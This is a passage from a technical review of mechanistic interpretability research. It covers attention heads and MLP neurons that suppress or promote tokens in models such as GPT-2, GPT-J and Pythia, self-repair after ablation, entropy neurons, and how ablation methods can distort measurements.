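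Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct demonstrations and declined with wrong ones. They call the decline "overthinking" because the prediction halfway through the model is better than the final one.

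Zero-ablating all GPT-J attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with shifted-label demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.6%, and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only about one point. Zero-ablating the late MLP layers instead gave 38.0% with shifted labels. The late heads therefore caused most of the harm in GPT-J. Removing late heads raised accuracy less in GPT-2 XL, from 42.0% to 46.1%, and lowered it slightly in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

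Halawi and colleagues suspected a kind of induction head that finds earlier inputs of the same class, attends to their labels and copies them. To find candidates, they gave each head a prefix-matching score:

score = (attention to labels of same-class inputs) − (attention to labels of other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

In the vegetable example, a head scores high if it attends from "beet" to the "sport" labels that follow the earlier vegetables. The scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layers.

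Zero-ablating the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, shrank the gap between accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with shifted ones by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets. GPT-J's average gap was 28 points, so this is a reduction of roughly 11 points. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by about 1.3 points. The heads were chosen on a separate toy dataset, which makes the result more convincing than if they had been chosen on the test tasks.

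Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy on wrong demonstrations and sometimes widened the gap. When the demonstrations had random labels, removing the selected heads narrowed the gap by 31% on average, while removing random heads widened it by 19%. When half the labels were correct and half were shifted, removing the selected heads narrowed the gap by 15% on average but widened it on some datasets, including by 20% on one that tests inference between sentences.

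These heads also pass much of the test for promotion. Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output and subtracted its contribution to the correct label's logit from its contribution to the wrong label's. The difference averaged 6.5 for the five heads and −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads (standard deviation 0.41). The wrong label varies with the input's class, so a head that always favoured "sport" would favour the wrong label on some prompts and the correct one on others, and its average would be near zero. The high average therefore suggests that the heads promote whichever label they attend to.

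The score is a difference, so a head that lowered the correct label by 6.5 would get the same score as one that raised the wrong label by 6.5. Copying is a much better explanation than suppression because the heads attend to the wrong labels. A remaining check is whether the same heads raise the correct label when the demonstrations are correct. The 1.3-point drop in accuracy after ablation is in the expected direction, but it is small, and accuracy rose slightly on some datasets.

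Heads can also contribute to this kind of error without writing the wrong answer themselves. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which the demonstrated answers are off by one. Path patching identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations, one of which attends to the previous token. Ablating one of these previous-token heads could raise the correct answer's probability by depriving a later head of its input. In that case, the logit lens would show that the ablated head's own output does little to promote the wrong answer.

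### False statements and memorized facts

A single false sentence in the prompt can change a model's answer, even without a pattern of wrong demonstrations. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then ask for that country's capital. They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B generated a sentence containing the memorized city 43% of the time and the stated city 26% of the time.

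Yu and colleagues scored each head by its direct effect on the difference between the logits of the memorized city and the city stated in the prompt. They called L15H7 a memory head because it consistently favoured the memorized city, and L19H14 an in-context head because it favoured the stated one. They then scaled a head's output by multiplying its value vectors by a constant.

Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the stated city to 86.2% and cut the share giving the memorized city to 4%. This intervention is stronger than ablation, which multiplies the output by zero. The negative factor reverses the head's output, so the head now suppresses the memorized city. That suppression may account for part of the change, so we can't tell from these figures how much ablation alone would achieve.

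Recall was harder to induce than copying. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorized cities only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports the same difference.

The in-context head promotes the wrong answer when the target is "Warsaw", but the memory head does so when a user supplies an updated fact and wants the model to use it.

Yu and colleagues also examined the memory head's weights. They applied singular value decomposition to its OV matrix and looked at which tokens lay along the most important directions. Many were geographical, whereas those of the in-context head were not. They concluded that the memory head promotes geographical information rather than truth in general. In support of this, the same scaling did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of false claims from many domains, where the shares of memorized and stated answers both fell.

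The decomposition is good evidence of the head's subject matter but weak evidence that the head promotes anything. Each direction the head writes to is paired with a direction it reads from, and reversing the sign of both leaves the matrix unchanged. A list of place names along a direction therefore doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers them. The logit difference doesn't show this either, since L15H7 could favour "Warsaw" by raising it or by lowering "London".

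Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used similar prompts about capitals. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the final position to particular words across a window of nine layers and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. When the model had answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital in the middle and late layers made the remembered answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made it less probable. The model apparently took the rival answer from the false capital and used the country's name to recall the fact.

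The experiment blocked every head in a layer at once. To find individual heads, Jin and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss was to each head's output, once with the memorized answer as the target and once with the stated answer. They averaged the absolute value of this sensitivity, so a head that raises an answer and one that lowers it can get the same score. Jin and colleagues, too, distinguished memory heads from context heads.

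They then used path patching to choose which heads to prune, or permanently remove. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, pruning to favor memory raised the average use of memorized answers on the capitals task from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning to favor context raised the use of answers stated in the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. The shift towards memory was much larger than the one Yu and colleagues got by amplifying one head, though the models and interventions differ.

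### The same GPT-2 heads with their roles reversed

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) best separates promotion from suppression. It uses 10,000 prompts of the iPhone type, built from CounterFact. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of them.

At the final position, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the false answer, "Google". The first three are the name movers from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where they attend to the correct name, such as "Mary", and copy it. They attend to "Google" in much the same way, but copying it promotes the wrong answer because the target is "Apple".

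L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that oppose "Mary" on IOI, help the correct answer here. Together they account for about 70% of the heads' total contribution towards the true answer, "Apple", and they do this almost entirely by lowering the logit of the false answer, "Google". Both attend mainly to "Google" and change its logit by −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest values of any heads in the model. They leave the logit of "Apple" below the average for their layers.

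Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the two heads' attention from the final position to the false answer by 5, without reducing their attention elsewhere, the share rose to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to about 50%.

### Do fact-favouring heads detect falsehoods?

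Ortu and colleagues describe these heads as strengthening the factual mechanism. Every prompt contained a false statement, so a head that suppresses any answer the model is about to copy would give the same results as one that specifically suppresses false answers. The results therefore don't show that scaling up these heads would make a model generally more truthful.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of the original results and then ran the missing comparison. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat a correct statement. The share of correct answers fell steadily as they increased the heads' attention, though it should have changed little if the heads acted only against falsehoods.

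GPT-2 small gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time with attention multiplied by 5, and less than 70% of the time with attention multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10. When it failed to repeat the fact, it mostly produced "the" or "also".

General damage from multiplying attention by 10 is unlikely to explain why the copying stops. As a partial control, Campregher and colleagues amplified random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small on the original prompts. The model mostly went on copying the false answer at factors up to 10, so stopping the copying depends on amplifying these particular heads.

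I think this makes general copy suppression the better account, as McDougall and colleagues' work on L10H7 would predict. Campregher and colleagues also support it by citing evidence that amplifying the memory head in Pythia-1.4B never produced more than 20% factual answers. That argument is weaker because Yu and colleagues report 50% on their full set of prompts.

The heads may still suppress false copies somewhat more than true ones. Testing this would require comparing their direct effects on true and false statements that the model is equally close to repeating. The evidence so far also comes mostly from amplifying the heads. Removing them when the prompt contains a true statement should make the correct answer more probable. If the model already repeats the statement almost every time, the share of correct answers can barely rise, so the effect would have to be measured in log-probability.

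Suppressing the false answer also doesn't guarantee that the model gives the true one. Campregher and colleagues noticed that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts the subject contained the answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains "Nintendo". They split the prompts by whether they contained this hint and multiplied the heads' attention by 10. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with the hint, but on only 23% of those without it. On the prompts without the hint, 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. In Pythia-6.9B the difference was much smaller, and the intervention raised true answers on prompts without the hint from about 30% to about 40%.

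A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), shows the same thing by turning the second sentence of the prompt into a question, for example "What company developed iPhone?" This change alone raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small to 49.8%, roughly the same as amplifying the heads did with the original format. The paper's tables label the amplified condition "ablated", but it multiplies attention by 5 and removes nothing.

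Amplifying the heads on the question prompts cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. True answers therefore replaced about 600 of the roughly 2,000 lost false answers, and other tokens replaced the remaining 1,400. If the heads recalled the fact, true answers should have risen more.

### Wording, subject matter and newer models

The size of these effects varies a lot with the prompt. Campregher and colleagues rephrased the sentences and counted how many of GPT-2 small's 10,000 answers were true.

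| Form of the false statement | Form of the sentence to complete | Attention unchanged | Attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iPhone was developed by …" | Same form | 412 | 5,032 |
| "Consider iPhone. It was developed by …" | "iPhone was developed by" | 2,186 | 7,651 |
| "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by …" | Same form | 10 | 2,990 |

The heads favoured the true answer in every case, but copying was much weaker when the two sentences had different forms. Dotsinski and colleagues found that amplification raised the share of true answers to 50% when the opening word was "Validate", but to only 31% when it was "Review".

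They also found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model gets right without the false statement, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was right on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they refiltered the data, amplification raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, so the main result still holds.

When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic, amplification made true answers outnumber false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecommunications. Prompts about vehicles and computers make up over half the dataset and largely concern products whose names begin with the maker's name, so much of the overall gain comes from prompts that contain the answer.

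Campregher and colleagues examined individual heads by type of answer, such as a location, language or organization. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength across types but kept the same sign. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the true answer for some types and the false answer for others. L24H5, for example, favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Its average over the whole dataset is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, so averaging over all prompts would hide its effect. They suggest that heads become more specialized in larger models, but say that confirming this would require testing several sizes of model from one family.

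The analysis of Pythia-6.9B also bears on L15H7, the memory head in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-6.9B, L20H18 is one of the heads that favour true answers and appear to suppress copies, and the directions in its OV matrix relate clearly to locations and languages. Geographical tokens in a head's weights are therefore compatible with suppression. L15H7 also has such tokens in its weights, but this doesn't establish what it does to "Warsaw" and "London".

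A clear division between a few opposing heads is harder to find in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that contributed heavily to the false answer, while contributions to the true answer were spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20's attention to the false answer had little effect, as did amplifying the two heads that most promoted the true answer. The share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either the computation is more evenly distributed in this model, or the logit lens is missing the heads that matter.

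Opposing heads may not have stable roles, even when researchers can identify them. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in vision-language models, a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between an image and what the model has memorized. In these models, attention tended to favour the image, while MLP layers tended to favour the memorized knowledge.

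### How strong is the evidence for promotion?

The name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-supported case of heads that promote a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues showed that these heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, and Ortu and colleagues later found that they attend to the false answer and promote it. Ortu and colleagues did not test how removing the name movers affects the output on these prompts, since their interventions in GPT-2 small targeted L10H7 and L11H10.

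The false induction heads in GPT-J probably promote the wrong label. The evidence comes from a removal experiment with a random-head control, and from the heads' attention and direct effects. The direct effects are given only as a difference between two labels, so they alone can't show whether the heads promote the wrong label or suppress the right one. But only an odd mechanism would produce all of these results without promoting the wrong label.

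The evidence is more indirect for the in-context head in Pythia-1.4B and the context heads that Jin and colleagues pruned. Both studies show that changing heads shifts the model's answers towards memory or towards the prompt. The natural explanation is that these heads promote the answer stated in the prompt, and the attention-blocking experiment supports this, but a change in the share of answers doesn't show which logit changed.

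The choice of prompts can make an ablation easier to interpret. A copy-suppressing head only suppresses tokens that appear earlier in the prompt. If removing a head raises the probability of "Apple" on a prompt that doesn't contain "Apple", the head probably wasn't suppressing a copy of it. The same conclusion doesn't hold for "Nintendo DS Lite" prompts, because the head could have been attending to "Nintendo" and lowering its logit.

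## How do MLP layers suppress tokens, and how does suppression change after an ablation?

Like some attention heads, MLP layers near the end of the network often lower the logit of a token the model is about to predict. They lower it less when an earlier component stops promoting that token. This weaker suppression offsets part of the effect of ablating the earlier component, so it is one cause of self-repair.

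### Late MLP layers and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model built like Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", from CounterFact with its false statements left out. For each prompt, they recorded each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. The prompts cover facts the model has learned, so its top prediction should usually be the correct answer. They then resample-ablated one layer at a time and recorded the direct effects again.

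In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then promoted the top prediction much more strongly than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect.

Many of the later MLP layers lowered the logit of the top prediction, which researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For example, if a layer's direct effect goes from −1.0 to −0.4, the token's logit ends up 0.6 higher than if the effect hadn't changed, even though the layer still lowers it.

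Wang and colleagues had suspected that this kind of compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla-type model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### How much do later layers restore?

To measure the total response to an ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later layers:

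compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

For each ablated attention layer, the researchers fitted a line across prompts relating this sum to the layer's own direct effect. If an attention layer had added 2 to the top prediction's logit and later layers restore 70% of the loss, they add back 1.4 and the logit falls by 0.6. The response was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the loss. For every ablated layer after the thirteenth, they restored less than the full loss, so ablation still lowered the logit on average.

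The 70% combines greater support from attention layers with weaker erasure by MLP layers. The MLP share changes with depth. Attention layers made up much more of the response when the ablated layer was early in the network. By layer 22, the MLP response was considerably more predictive of the total, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers.

Compensation also tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The size of the compensation was therefore very predictable at that layer, but later layers did not necessarily restore 92% of the logit.

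### Suppression by single neurons

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so a layer can raise a token's logit overall while some of its neurons lower it. Rushing and Nanda found this in Pythia-160M when they resample-ablated L10H11, a head just before the final MLP layer. They tracked the correct next token in The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and looked at the 2% of cases where the final MLP layer compensated most for the ablation. In each case, they identified the neuron that contributed most.

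That neuron usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the intact model, and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always had a positive direct effect on that token, so measuring only the layer's direct effect would have missed the suppression.

Suppose a head adds x to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head. If a third component drives both, ablating the head leaves the neuron's suppression in place.

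Selecting the neurons with the largest increases could exaggerate the pattern somewhat, since it favours neurons that started low. But this alone wouldn't explain why the neurons mostly stayed negative after the ablation, which is what we would expect if they were suppressing the token less.

A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda caution that many other neurons also change slightly, and that these changes partly cancel out. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in a final MLP layer barely respond and that the other 40% make small but non-negligible changes.

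In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, most of the top compensating neurons were suppressing the correct token before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top one suppressed it on average, so weaker suppression explains less of the compensation by its other neurons. The neurons involved also vary between prompts. On the tokens where Pythia-160M compensated most for ablating head L10H11, no neuron was among the top ten compensators more than 16% of the time.

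### Neurons that suppress groups of tokens

This variation may arise partly because different neurons suppress different groups of tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to estimate how the neuron changes every token's logit when active. Some neurons strongly lowered the logits of a few related tokens and left most others nearly unchanged. One of these neurons lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers those of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

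In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights, neurons that promote particular groups of tokens became increasingly common from about halfway through the model. At the very end, the mix shifted suddenly towards neurons that suppress such groups. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

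Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is therefore often active just before a year, when it directly lowers the correct token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a token from the group is plausible but not certain.

For example, suppose years have a combined probability of 90% and a neuron lowers all their logits by 1. Their combined probability falls to about 77%, but their probabilities relative to one another don't change. If the next token is a year, its log-probability falls by 0.16. If it isn't, its log-probability rises by 0.84. The neuron therefore lowers the model's average loss if the next token is a year in less than about 84% of such cases, even if it makes the correct token less likely in most of them.

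This fits the idea that suppression neurons correct overconfidence, but the evidence comes from the neurons' weights and when they fire. Gurnee and colleagues did not report how ablating the suppression neurons changes the correct token's probability. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), zero-ablated neurons that respond to the same inputs in differently initialized models and found that this changed the output much more than ablating other neurons did, as measured by KL divergence. That measure doesn't show whether the correct token's probability rose or fell, and the study did not test suppression neurons separately.

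### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A neuron can lower the correct token's probability without suppressing any token in particular. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation divided the residual stream by a larger number. This brought the logits closer together and made the model less certain, with little change in the ranking of tokens. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is.

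*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix converts a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the input space have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output makes the residual stream longer without favouring any token, and the normalisation then shrinks the rest of the stream.

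To see what this does to the correct token, suppose the normalisation multiplies all logits by a factor c. The probability of token v is then proportional to exp(c·l_v), and the log-probability of the target t changes with c at a rate of

l_t − Σ_v p_v l_v

Shrinking the logits therefore lowers the target's probability if its logit is above the probability-weighted average logit, and raises it if its logit is below. In the three-token example with logits of 3, 2 and 0, multiplying them by 0.8 lowers the first token's probability from 0.71 to 0.65, and raises the second's from 0.26 to 0.29 and the third's from 0.04 to 0.06. Ablating an entropy neuron reverses this effect, so it raises the correct token's probability when that token is the model's top prediction and lowers it when that token is well behind.

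Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the normalisation was responsible by mean-ablating neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text, once letting the final normalisation factor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a large difference for the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and removed most of the ablation's effect for some of them, so a logit-lens reading would miss most of what these neurons do.

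They also examined what entropy neurons do at their natural activations, which Gurnee and colleagues had not established. In GPT-2 small, neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378) slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. For example, when the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", the neuron was active and reduced the loss.

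The same neuron responds to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the second pass by as much as 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level, so these heads appear to cause the increase. Where an induction head correctly continues the repetition, the neuron reduces the model's confidence in the right token. L10H7 also reduces this confidence, but by lowering the logit of the repeated token itself.

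Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They also found "token frequency neurons", which change each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. When neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M is more active, it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Ablating the neuron reduced the loss on tokens the model already ranked first.

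### Self-repair from normalisation alone

The final normalisation can also compensate for an ablation without any neuron responding, because the remaining logits grow when its divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda measured how often the divisor shrank when they ablated head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head most supported the correct answer. It shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

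They suggest this happens because components often write in similar directions when they support the same answer. Removing one then shortens the combined vector considerably, and a substitute from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to make up the lost length.

On average, normalisation made up about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers of several models. Rushing and Nanda regard this as a rough indication that the mechanism matters. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because dividing by very small direct effects produced extreme values. The 30% can't be added to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found, since they come from different models, prompts and ablations.

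Self-repair varies so much between tokens that it sometimes exceeds the effect the ablation removed. On prompts where this happens, a head that directly supports the correct token can count as a negative component even though it does not suppress that token.

### When there is nothing left to suppress

Attention heads that suppress copied tokens produce self-repair in the same way as the neurons. The clearest measurements come from IOI in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, which copy "Mary", and measured how much each later head directly contributed to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" before and after. If x_c is a component's contribution before the ablation and y_c its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

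(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

Suppose the two negative heads together go from −2.0 to −1.2, and the other heads together go from 0.1 to 1.3. The negative heads account for 0.8 of the total increase of 2.0, or 40%. The actual share for L10H7 and L11H10 was 39%. These two heads still write against "Mary", but less strongly because the name movers no longer predict it. Their share depends on every other change in the sum, including any negative ones, so it describes this one ablation rather than a fixed property of the heads.

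Backup heads also contribute to the repair. They have little effect on the logit difference in the intact model but start to copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing. McDougall and colleagues compared the two groups:

| Heads | When the name movers predict "Mary" | What they write when they attend to "Mary" | After the name movers' ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more | Lower its logit | Attend less and suppress less |
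| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less | Raise its logit | Attend more and copy more |

The weights also support this account. McDougall and colleagues combined the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrix that determines where a later head attends, and tested the result on 141 names. The negative heads tended to attend to the name that the name mover had copied, while the backup heads tended to avoid it.

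The signal that controls the backup heads is less clear. Removing the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, so these must respond mainly to something else that the name movers write. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and that they do so on IOI if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The term "backup" therefore describes what these heads do in this experiment, and probably not a specialized role.

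*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar division in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from the context, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened. By the tenth head, the suppression had almost disappeared.

The study also kept the retrieval heads but blocked their output from directly reaching selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads became less negative, as expected if they respond directly to what the retrieval heads write. The backup heads hardly responded, or contributed slightly less, so their response to ablation must depend on some other change that happens only when the retrieval heads are fully ablated. The study also found self-repair in OPT and Llama models, but the experiments removed unequal contributions from each model, so they don't show which repairs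 itself most.

Removing a suppressing head can also make another head suppress more, which reduces the gain. For example, L11H10 suppresses "Mary" more strongly when L10H7 is removed. McDougall and colleagues isolated this interaction on web text. They ablated L10H7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect on the output. L11H10 then suppressed tokens that L10H7 was already suppressing, and the model's loss rose. When they restored the connection between the two heads, the loss rose only about half as much. The KL divergence barely changed, however, so the result depends on the measure.

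*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that "repair" reflects a standing opposition between components that is already present in the intact model, rather than a special response set off by an ablation. It varied how strongly particular components were active and measured how the total effect of others changed. On IOI, all seven heads that fitted the predicted relationship were what it calls counterweights. This agrees with the account of negative heads, which suppress a token less when earlier components predict it less strongly, whether because of an ablation or an ordinary change in the text. The argument fits backup heads less well, since they do little in the intact model on IOI.

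Self-repair can also change during fine-tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI and found that self-repair for the name mover L9H9 grew roughly linearly before shifting abruptly. The measurement did not distinguish weaker suppression from greater copying by other heads.

### Suppression or clean-up?

A component may have a negative direct effect on a token without responding to the model's prediction. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by deleting information that later layers no longer need. If the deleted vector happens to point partly towards a token's unembedding, deleting it looks like suppression of that token.

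Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in the residual stream a with the ratio

(a · b) / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. When Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from what these heads read and copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were reading L0H2's output and writing roughly its negative.

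Janiak and colleagues also compared direct effects on the difference between the model's top two predictions across samples of the training data. On average, the part of the layer-2 heads' output that came from reading L0H2 cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to that difference.

They then wrote prompts on which L0H2 seemed to support the right answer. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and L0H2's direct effect also favours "bottom". But when they gave the head unrelated text instead, its direct effect stayed about the same. That text had no information about the cupboard, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to choose "bottom".

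The layer-2 heads remove a vector that L0H2 writes on almost any text. From the direct effects on this prompt alone, L0H2 would seem to promote "bottom" and the layer-2 heads to suppress it. Ablating the layer-2 heads might raise the probability of "bottom", because more of that vector would reach the output. They would then be negative components on this prompt without opposing the model's prediction.

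Both clean-up and suppression can weaken after an ablation, so weaker opposition doesn't show which one a component is doing. Ablating L0H2 leaves the layer-2 heads with nothing to remove, so their negative direct effect disappears. L10H7 also suppresses "Mary" less without the name movers. A better test is to change the prediction while keeping the earlier component's output the same. A component that suppresses the prediction will change what it opposes, while one that cleans up will still oppose the earlier component's output. L10H7 behaves like a suppressor on this test, since adding only the unembedding direction of "Mary" to its query makes it attend more to "Mary".

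The late MLP layers in the Chinchilla-type model are harder to classify. They oppose the top prediction on prompts with many different answers, which suggests suppression. But the attention layers also write those answers into the residual stream, so MLP layers that deleted the attention layers' output would have much the same effect. McGrath and colleagues describe the behaviour as "erasure/memory-management" and do not settle what the MLP layers respond to.

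The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are most common at the very end of the network. Clearing space is useful only if later layers need it, so lowering a token's logit there is more likely to be a way of adjusting the prediction. This argument is weaker for MLP layers several layers before the end, where both explanations remain possible.

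## Can the way of measuring create or hide the effect?

The way of measuring can both create and hide the effect, even within one study. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small's attention heads on indirect object identification (IOI) with several methods. One method made L0H10 look like a negative component, although this head helps the model choose the correct name, "Mary". Another method missed L11H10, which lowers the logit of "Mary".

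Zhang and Nanda restored heads instead of removing them. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, inserted one head's output from the original prompt, and measured the change. Restoring a helpful head raises the score for "Mary", and restoring a negative head lowers it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

### What goes in the component's place

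L0H10 looked negative only when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John". On an ordinary prompt, the head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is repeated. The noise largely destroyed this attention pattern. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the second "John" to "Mary", which produces another normal IOI sentence, L0H10 no longer looked negative.

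The noise also disrupted later heads. The name movers normally give "Mary" an average attention of 0.58, but with noise they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values recovered the full logit difference after the name change but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training.

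Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes what the component computed about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as if to a different prompt, or receive a mixture of signals that normal text never produces.

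Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction on prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson found the constant a by gradient descent. They compared it with other replacements for the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

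| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched-sentence results |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on another random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing the output with zero does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant. Both replacements delete everything the component computed about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing, in which the inserted value disrupts the computation in later components.

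These figures can't show whether removing a component helps, because Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions, so a change that makes the correct token more probable also counts as damage. If loss were measured against the correct tokens instead, optimal ablation would make it easy for a component to look negative. It uses the constant with the lowest loss, so a component that looks negative under zero ablation must look at least as negative under optimal ablation. On IOI, where every answer is a name, the best constant might simply raise the logits of all names, which would make even a component that had done nothing seem harmful.

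The replacement can also change the size of a real effect. The table shows how much the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would rise after the removal of three idealized heads, if later layers didn't respond. The swapped prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".

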